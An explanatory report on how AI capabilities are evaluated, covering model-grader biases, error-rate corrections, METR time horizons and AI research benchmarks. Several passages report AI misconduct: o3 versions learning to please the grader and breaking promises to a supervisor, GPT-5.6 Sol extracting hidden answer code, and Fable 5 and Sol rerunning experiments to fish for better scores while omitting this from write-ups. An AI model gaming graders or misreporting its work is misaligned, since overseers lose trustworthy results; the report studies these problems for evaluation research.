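Order bias is the easiest to deal with. An evaluator can show each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and record a tie if the grader's preference changes. Alternatively, the evaluator can randomise the order, as GDPval-AA does. If a grader picks the first of two equally good deliverables 60% of the time, each model will be first in about half of its comparisons, so the advantage cancels out on average. Individual verdicts remain unreliable, so the evaluator needs more of them.

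Bias toward length or style is harder to identify, because both can be part of a deliverable's quality. GPT-5's win rate on GDPval rose by five percentage points with human graders after OpenAI's instructions improved its formatting, and a client would presumably have preferred the tidier files too. To show that a model grader is biased, an evaluator has to compare its choices with experts' choices on the same pairs of deliverables. If the model picks the longer report 65% of the time and experts pick it 55% of the time, the model overvalues length by ten percentage points relative to the experts, who may overvalue it themselves.

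### Preference for a model's own work

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may really be the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, separates these possibilities by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other models give the same answer. Every model tested ranked its own answers more favourably than the other models did, including models whose answers rarely came first.

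The obvious safeguards did little to reduce the graders' bias towards their own answers. Removing the rubric did not weaken it, so the models were not just rewarding answers that suited the criteria. Telling the graders which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8% rather than increasing it, so hiding the names offers little protection. Graders also favoured another model from their own family about as much as they favoured themselves, so using a sibling model as the grader does not remove the bias.

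*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same bias outside medicine, in every model it tested that can process images as well as text. The bias was relatively small in GPT-4o and relatively large in Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Qwen models graded other Qwen models, nine of the 12 pairings showed some favouritism.

More capable models may not be fairer graders. Yang, Hu and colleagues studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the study found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference bias and could make it worse.

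Benchmarks of real-world work usually test whether AI has reached a professional's standard, so a grader's preference for AI work over human work would be more worrying than favouritism between models. GDPval's automatic grader, for example, chooses between a model's deliverable and a professional's. If such a grader undervalued human work, the results could suggest that models had reached the professional standard when experts would disagree.

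Even a small bias can change a ranking. GDPval-AA uses graders from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have models in the ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that an Anthropic grader judged a third of a Claude model's contests and raised its expected score in those by five percentage points. The model's overall score would rise by 1.7 percentage points, equivalent to about 12 rating points between evenly matched models. Claude Opus 5.5 was only nine rating points ahead of Meta's best model in late November, so a lead of this size means little unless the graders' favouritism has been measured.

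A panel of graders from different developers reduces the influence of any one model's favouritism. It does not help with biases that all the graders share, such as a preference for confident prose. If the comparison includes human work, every grader may undervalue it.

### Models that learn what graders want

Grading can become less reliable if the model being graded learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets a high score, which is usually also what the user wants. In those cases, a model that has learned to do the task well behaves identically to one that has learned only to get high scores.

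*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of its users or developer. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They taught one copy that the automatic grader used in training prefers a certain behaviour and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer the opposite. They taught the other copy the reverse. If the two copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preferences the model follows. Stating the preferences in the prompt would work less well, because models often recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer they think will look good.

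The researchers first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, though it had trouble with the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run, which included no safety training. They began with harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or leadership. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the models' behaviour changed much less over the run.

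In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

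What the model believed the grader wanted changed how often it broke its promise by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader wanted a finished task did not make it less honest. It became much more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it had read in the same documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

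These versions of o3 were not finished products, and the trend was weaker on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also studied beliefs about a grader of code, not how models behave when another model grades a legal memo. But their results are a reason to distrust out-of-date validation. If developers use model graders in training, later models may learn to produce reports that look right to such graders without being right. A benchmark with a similar grader would then show more progress than expert grading would. Checking the grader against experts on older models' work would not reveal this, because those models had not yet learned to produce such reports.

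### Correcting for a grader's errors

If an evaluator knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, a simple formula can correct the overall score. Suppose a model grader passes 50% of a model's deliverables. Validation has shown that it passes 90% of good work and rejects 70% of bad work, so it wrongly passes the other 30%. The observed pass rate combines the good work it passes and the bad work it passes:

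observed rate = 0.9 × true rate + 0.3 × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + share of bad work rejected − 1) ÷ (share of good work passed + share of bad work rejected − 1)

= (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 33%

Suppose 100 of 300 deliverables are good. If the grader passes 90 of the good ones and 60 of the 200 bad ones, it passes 150 in total, or 50% of all deliverables. Of those 150 passes, 60 (40%) are mistakes.

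In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and uses the same error rates as an example. With these rates, the grader overstates any true score below 75% and understates any above it. If 95% of a model's work is good, the model would appear to score 87%. The grader also makes differences look smaller, since a ten-point increase in the true score raises the observed score by only six points.

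The correction reduces bias but increases uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose experts have graded 100 good and 100 bad deliverables to estimate those rates. Lee and colleagues' variance formula would then give the corrected score of 33% a margin of error of about 10 points, even if the grader had marked an unlimited number of tasks. With a benchmark of 220 tasks, the margin would be about 15 points, compared with 7 for the uncorrected score. Most of the calibration uncertainty in this example comes from the error rate on bad work, so it would be better to have experts grade about 150 bad deliverables and 50 good ones. Lee and colleagues recommend grading a small pilot sample first to find the best split.

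A poor grader makes the correction nearly useless. If it passes 60% of good work and 50% of bad work, the formula's denominator is only 0.1, so the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that it fails when the two accuracy rates add up to 1, because the grader's verdicts then contain no information.

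When a result is rare, even a good grader's errors can distort the count. The study of scientific reviews applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. GPT-5.4 had wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, and at that rate it would find about 2,100 similar pairs even if there were none. Because that rate is based on only three errors, the number to subtract is uncertain.

### When error rates differ between models

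The most serious problem arises when an evaluator measures the grader's error rates once and uses them for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this is valid only if the error rates are the same for all of them. The evidence of self-preference suggests that they often differ.

Suppose two models each produce good work 33% of the time, and the grader passes 90% of good work from either. The grader belongs to the first model's family, and it rejects only 70% of that model's bad work but 85% of the second model's. If the evaluator measured the grader's error rates on the first model alone, the results would be as follows.

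| | True rate | Observed rate | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from the grader's family | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Model from another developer | 33% | 40% | 17% |

The grader's favouritism creates a gap of 10 points between equally good models, and the correction widens it to 17.

Error rates can also change with the quality of the work. Suppose PaperBench's grader wrongly passed 17% of unmet criteria and wrongly failed 17% of met ones. An attempt that met no criteria would then score about 17%, but o3-mini's attempts averaged 2.6%, and the formula would give them a true score of −22%. The grader must have rejected nearly all of the unmet criteria in these attempts, probably because many of the attempts were too incomplete to leave any doubt. As models improve, their mistakes become harder to see, so a grader that reliably rejected older models' bad work may miss errors in newer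 models' work.

The remedy for grader bias is to have experts grade a random sample of each model's deliverables. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method that adjusts the experts' pass rate on the sample using the model grader's verdicts. Suppose experts pass 30% of the sample, while the model grader passes 46% of the sample and 50% of all the deliverables. The sample was then probably slightly worse than average, so the simplest version of the method adds the four-point difference to the experts' pass rate and estimates a true rate of 34%. A refined version adds only part of the difference, depending on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the experts'. The method works even if the grader is biased towards the model being tested, because the same bias affects both of the grader's pass rates. But it requires new expert grading for every model, and avoiding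 that expense was the main reason for using a model grader.

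## Expressing task difficulty as human working time

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on Epoch AI's own work and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The ratio between these scores is meaningless because the tasks and scoring rules differ. Even within one benchmark, a percentage depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks, and it has little room to rise once the benchmark is saturated.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, METR, 2025) proposed the time horizon as a different unit. A model's 50% horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. People who have never seen the tasks can still understand hours, and the scale has no maximum. But METR can only measure a long horizon if it has tasks long enough for models to fail.

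### Timing people and running models

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of its tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, usually gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long, so one slow attempt has less influence than in an ordinary average.

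Each model attempts every task several times, typically six to eight. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before METR analyses the results. In June 2026, *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reported that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

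### From success rates to a horizon

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which predicts a lower chance of success on longer tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) writes the curve in this form:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is 50%, whatever the slope. The slope determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success.

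The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, 1 + (t/h)^b must equal 1.25, so

80% horizon = h × 0.25^(1/b)

A model with h = 27 hours and b = 1 has an 80% horizon of 27 × 0.25 = 6.75 hours. The table compares this model with one that has the same 50% horizon but a shallower slope.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success, b = 1 | Chance of success, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
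| 16 minutes | 99% | 94% |
| 3 hours | 90% | 79% |
| 6.75 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 81 hours | 25% | 34% |

The column for b = 0.6 is closer to at least one real model. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours. The 80% figure is therefore more useful to someone who wants to rely on a model's work. A 99% horizon would be even more useful, but METR does not publish one because it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

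### Tasks nobody has completed

If nobody has attempted a task, or everybody who tried has failed, a METR researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. This is common for the tasks that matter most for measuring current models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the test, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human completion times for only five of them.

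Alexander Barry examined the accuracy of these estimates in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note METR published in March 2026. He compared estimates with later human times for tasks that had both, and calculated that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours, or 32. Timing one person is only a little more accurate, with 80% of attempts within a factor of three, though averaging several people's times reduces the error.

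With errors of this size, a task can rank among the longest in the collection just because somebody overestimated it, so the labels on the longest tasks are probably too high on average. A model that completes those tasks is then assigned too long a horizon.

Leaving out failed human attempts creates an error in the other direction. Someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task would take them longer than ten hours, but METR's average includes only successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry's correction for noisy task lengths lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. The two corrections might roughly offset each other, but both are too uncertain to say whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

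### From one hour to 27 hours

The first version, in March 2025, had 170 tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and the leading model's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the new set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a margin of error from about 3 to 12 hours. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The models had not changed, and METR attributes the differences mainly to the new selection of tasks and to chance.

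Progress also looked faster because older models moved down and newer ones moved up. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had no strict rule for which tasks to include, and it acknowledges that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Models soon became too capable for this version as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, and that length is hard to locate if the model succeeds at most of the long tasks and the suite has none over 30 hours. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

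In November 2026 METR published results that included new, harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. They also report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. According to Newsroom America, METR estimates that the added tasks take people far longer than the original ones. The update also includes research tasks that need expert judgement, and models did less well on these.

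Comparing 27 hours with Opus 4.6's 12 is not a reliable way to measure the speed of progress, because the two horizons come from different tasks and Opus 4.6's margin of error was so wide that it included 27 hours. The comparison would imply that the horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, a doubling time of seven or eight months, which is about half the speed METR reports.

### How much depends on the analysis

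Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of the tasks available in early 2026, so its time horizon was unusually sensitive to METR's choices. The table shows its horizon when Barry changed one choice at a time, and then two together.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
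| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, the model's results are better than in reality, yet its horizon is shorter. This happens because of the shape of the logistic curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Fitting those failures requires a shallow curve, which stays above 50% for longer but falls below 80% sooner. When Barry removed the failures on short tasks, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

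The choice of curve affected recent models' 50% horizons less than the choice of tasks did. The alternative curves that Barry considered reasonable lowered these horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model was the most accurate on tasks left out of the fitting.

The drop on private tasks is harder to interpret. It comes almost entirely from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. A model might have seen such tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at that kind of work. Barry takes the result to illustrate how much a few tasks can matter. He considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

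Errors in the human times affect doubling times less than they affect the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would stay the same, because multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change how fast they grow.

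An error that grows with task length would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have assigned stronger programmers to harder tasks, and asks METR for the data to check. If METR did, the long tasks would look too short compared with the short ones, newer models' measured horizons would be too low, and actual progress would be faster than the trend. The reanalysis also cannot show how using other tasks would have changed the results. METR's change of tasks in January shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations.

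### When ten times longer is not much harder

On METR's graph, an increase from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the two increases represent similar improvements. They used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, based on which models succeeded at it. They then used a spline, a flexible curve, to see how this difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans.

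The spline relating human working time to task difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI models than one that takes 2 minutes. It was therefore much easier for models to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

This changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the new curves and METR's nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also gave each model an ability score not based on minutes, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's graph is evidently a good record of progress on these tasks, even where its estimates in minutes are slightly wrong.

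Their result is more of a warning about longer tasks. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond a day of human work. If 100-hour tasks were barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, a small improvement could lift a model's horizon from 30 hours to 100, and the graph would show a sudden acceleration. If difficulty instead rose steeply over that range, real progress would look like a slowdown.

The method also depends on human time being a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. It is a good guide for METR's software tasks as a whole, but Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and the same finding by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of tasks from the labour market. In those areas, a time horizon might mean very little even if it is easy to calculate.

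### Messy tasks

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work, since they have complete instructions and a definite test of success. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks in the original collection for messiness. They gave each task one point for each of 16 features that make real work harder than a test, such as coordinating with others in real time, using up a limited resource or facing a novel situation. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above eight.

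Models did worse on the messier tasks than task length alone would predict. But they improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which is some evidence that the trend does not depend on unusually tidy problems. However, the evidence covers only mildly messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15 for messiness.

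The tasks are also clean in that they are scored automatically. Automatic scoring can lengthen time horizons considerably, as METR's study of code that maintainers would merge showed.

### What a 27-hour horizon does not mean

A horizon of 27 hours, more than three working days, does not mean that a model can do an employee's job for three days. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's graph to suggest that models may soon replace much of the world's office staff.

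The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer or someone in their first week. An employee who already knows the project might need much less time for work that METR rates at 27 hours. The employee's other work may also depend on things they learned from colleagues and never wrote down, which the tasks leave out by design. Most of the tasks are also technical. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

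The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's long tasks are meant to be single pieces of work, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair reveals another problem. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

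A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first version. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if every task had a 50% chance of success on each attempt. In that case, three independent attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, compared with about 63% for GPT-5's pattern, assuming a 50% chance on the mixed third.

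The curve also does not show how a model's risk of making a fatal mistake changes during a long task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that a shallow curve like Opus 4.6's is compatible with a risk that stays constant, rises or falls as the model works. If the risk were the same in every hour, dividing a project into shorter pieces would not change the total risk. METR tests each task at only one length, so we cannot tell from its results which pattern is correct. To find out whether a model becomes less reliable as it works, an evaluator would have to record when each run went wrong.

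## AI research tasks with a number to improve

To calculate a time horizon, evaluators score each attempt as a success or a failure. But machine-learning researchers often try to make a model train faster or predict better by as much as they can. Evaluators can test this kind of work by giving an AI agent a working system, a computing budget and one number to improve, then comparing its improvement with what people achieved. A program can measure the result, and nobody has to choose a pass mark.

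### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench (2024) is an early test of this kind. It has seven environments, which are small research problems with starting code and access to powerful graphics processors (GPUs). In one, the task is to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new examples). In another, the task is to find the best settings for a large training run using only small runs.

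METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and put all the results on a common scale:

normalised score = (attempt − starting solution) ÷ (reference solution − starting solution)

The starting code scores 0, and a strong solution that METR prepared in advance scores 1. METR scores running times on a logarithmic scale, so every halving earns the same credit. If the original script takes 400 seconds and the reference takes 100, a script that takes 200 seconds scores 0.5 and one that takes 50 seconds scores 1.5. The experts improved on the starting code in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%.

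Whether people or agents did better depended on the time allowed. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than a person, but they gained less from extra time.

On the human side, METR's 32-hour result is the best of four separate attempts by experts who each had eight hours. PaperBench, where people overtook OpenAI's o1 after about a day, is better evidence that people also got more out of long continuous work.

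RE-Bench tested models from 2024, and their successors have largely closed this gap. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. However, METR set those tasks itself, and it is harder to improve a system that specialists have already been improving for years.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time on the same hardware from about 45 minutes to under two.

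A second version of the contest counts training steps instead of minutes. At each step, the model processes a batch of text and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the model's parameters. Contestants in this version may change only the optimiser, the schedule for its settings, the initial parameters and a few other settings.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce improvements that people had already made, and found that they struggled even with detailed hints. By 2026 agents were setting records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs on the step-counting version. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990.

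Prime Intellect sells computing power and tools for training models, so it benefits if customers believe that agents can do useful research on rented GPUs. But it has published the records of its best runs, and its conclusions about the agents are not especially favorable.

### How a record counts

Prime Intellect repeated the experiment on a larger scale in August 2026, with 153 runs by 18 models (*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*). Each agent had a machine with eight GPUs, a rulebook and a single instruction to reach the target in as few steps as possible without stopping to ask for help. The agents had no internet access, because agents in earlier experiments had focused too much on other contestants' submissions.

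Training involves randomness, such as the initial values of the model's parameters, so the same recipe gives a slightly different loss each time. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from random starting points that it could not change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, slightly under the target of 3.28, so a recipe whose true average was exactly 3.28 would pass only about once in a thousand tries.

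That margin of 0.00141 also shows how much results vary by chance. For luck alone to reach it so rarely, the average of eight runs must have a standard deviation of about 0.00046, and a single run one of about 0.0013. A single run can therefore easily hide a real improvement of 0.001 or make a useless change look like progress. Prime Intellect fixed the random starting points because agents in its earlier experiments had exploited the statistical test by choosing how many samples to take.

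The headline measure has the same form as RE-Bench's normalised score, with the best human result as the reference:

share of the human record gap closed = (baseline − agent's record) ÷ (baseline − human record)

The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, so its share was

(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 ÷ 690 = 81.7%

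Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%, compared with 21% for the human record, so the 81.7% figure is not how much faster it trained the model.

Both ends of the scale are approximate. The contest had accepted the baseline recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test. If the human record also needed 40 more steps to pass, Fable 5's share would be 86.8%. The human record was also still awaiting acceptance. Opus 4.7 had held the record in May, so whoever set the later human record may have learned from an AI's work.

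### What separated the models

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's best run. The table shows five of the results, with the 24-hour shares calculated from the step counts.

| Model | Days | Experiments | Gap closed after 24 hours | Final steps | Final gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.7 | 811 | 40.6% | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 292 | 35.5% | 2,920 | 53.6% |
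| Kimi K3 | 3.6 | not given | 23.9% | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | 963 | 18.8% | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 185 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 8.1% |

The runs lasted for different lengths of time, so the final column is not a fair ranking. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. Fable 5 then had three times as long as Opus 5. After 24 hours the two were 35 steps apart, less than the typical gap of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 could therefore be due to luck and extra time. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is more convincing, since Sol had six days and carried out more experiments.

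The models mostly found the same ideas, but the weaker ones often discarded good ones. They rejected a whole approach after one unlucky run, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of bugs it had introduced. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but improved them together.

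The rulebook's estimate of the noise was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. Researchers need this skill outside the contest too. But no agent produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked all resembled published ones. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the contest discourages originality or the models lack it.

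### METR's version: improvement per dollar

METR used the timed version of the contest to measure how much improvement an agent can achieve with a given amount of money. Six AI models started from the code behind the March 2026 record, which trained the contest's model in about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including GPU costs.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contestants and used a model to estimate the effort behind other records. It concluded that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It could then calculate an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

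Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, by which point it had made training about 1.3% faster. Its final improvement was about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work would produce about 4% at METR's rate. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a final improvement of about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their solutions.

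The dollar figures depend heavily on the uncertain price of human work. The contestants' estimates left out most of the time they had spent thinking and talking about ideas, which one contestant put at 500 hours over the year. Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400 if a 1% improvement costs $10,000, and falls to $120 if it costs $1,000, which would put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. The size of the improvements is a safer measure, and they were small on any of these assumptions.

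METR also asked the contest's maintainer whether the agents' changes were worth keeping. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within 0.001 of the target. That saves time in a contest to reach an exact loss but is too fragile for ordinary use. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training data, a kind of improvement people often contribute. Most of the other changes were small adjustments to settings, which are less likely to help with other models.

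Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% of the gap in Prime Intellect's test but made training only about 1.5% faster in METR's. These results are compatible because the tests had very different starting points. Prime Intellect's agents began well behind the record, when many known techniques could still help. METR's began after dozens of contestants, and at least one AI agent, had already found most of the easier improvements. According to Prime Intellect, agents in a third test, run by the company Intology, recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days on one machine without internet access.

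### InnovationEval: can an agent invent a method?

Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test invention more directly. An agent must develop a new technique for post-training, the stage at which developers improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The agent has to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and write them up. Its technique must outscore a strong existing baseline.

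Epoch compared the agents' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The score is the agent's improvement over the baseline as a percentage of SDPO's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper in training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying methods it already knew, but its technique made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

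Both models overstated their results. When progress stalled, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), so the selection was deliberate. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Prime Intellect's eight fixed starting points were meant to prevent this kind of selection. Without such a rule, someone has to check every result, which uses up some of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

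Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, were available by the time Epoch finished its write-up. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO. It searched the starting code for that name but didn't credit the method in its own write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the paper's result, and Fable 5 didn't match it even when Epoch gave it the text. The models therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

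Epoch's answer to whether AI can automate AI research is "not yet". The evidence is a single task, and the comparison is demanding because Epoch chose a paper that had succeeded. Many human projects with the same budget would have produced nothing worth publishing, so a score of 15% does not show that the models did worse than a typical researcher would have. To test that, Epoch would have to give the same 3,000 GPU-hours to several human teams that had not read the paper. The misleading write-ups are a problem however well human teams would do. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

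### When someone else has chosen the metric

Fable 5 closed most of the gap to the human record in the speedrun and achieved nothing useful in InnovationEval. Both tests had a clear number to improve, so a measurable goal alone doesn't explain its success in the speedrun. It more likely succeeded because many small, known changes add up in the speedrun, and an agent can try hundreds of them. Fable 5 ran 811 experiments on eight GPUs over 8.7 days, using roughly 1,670 GPU-hours, or about two per experiment.

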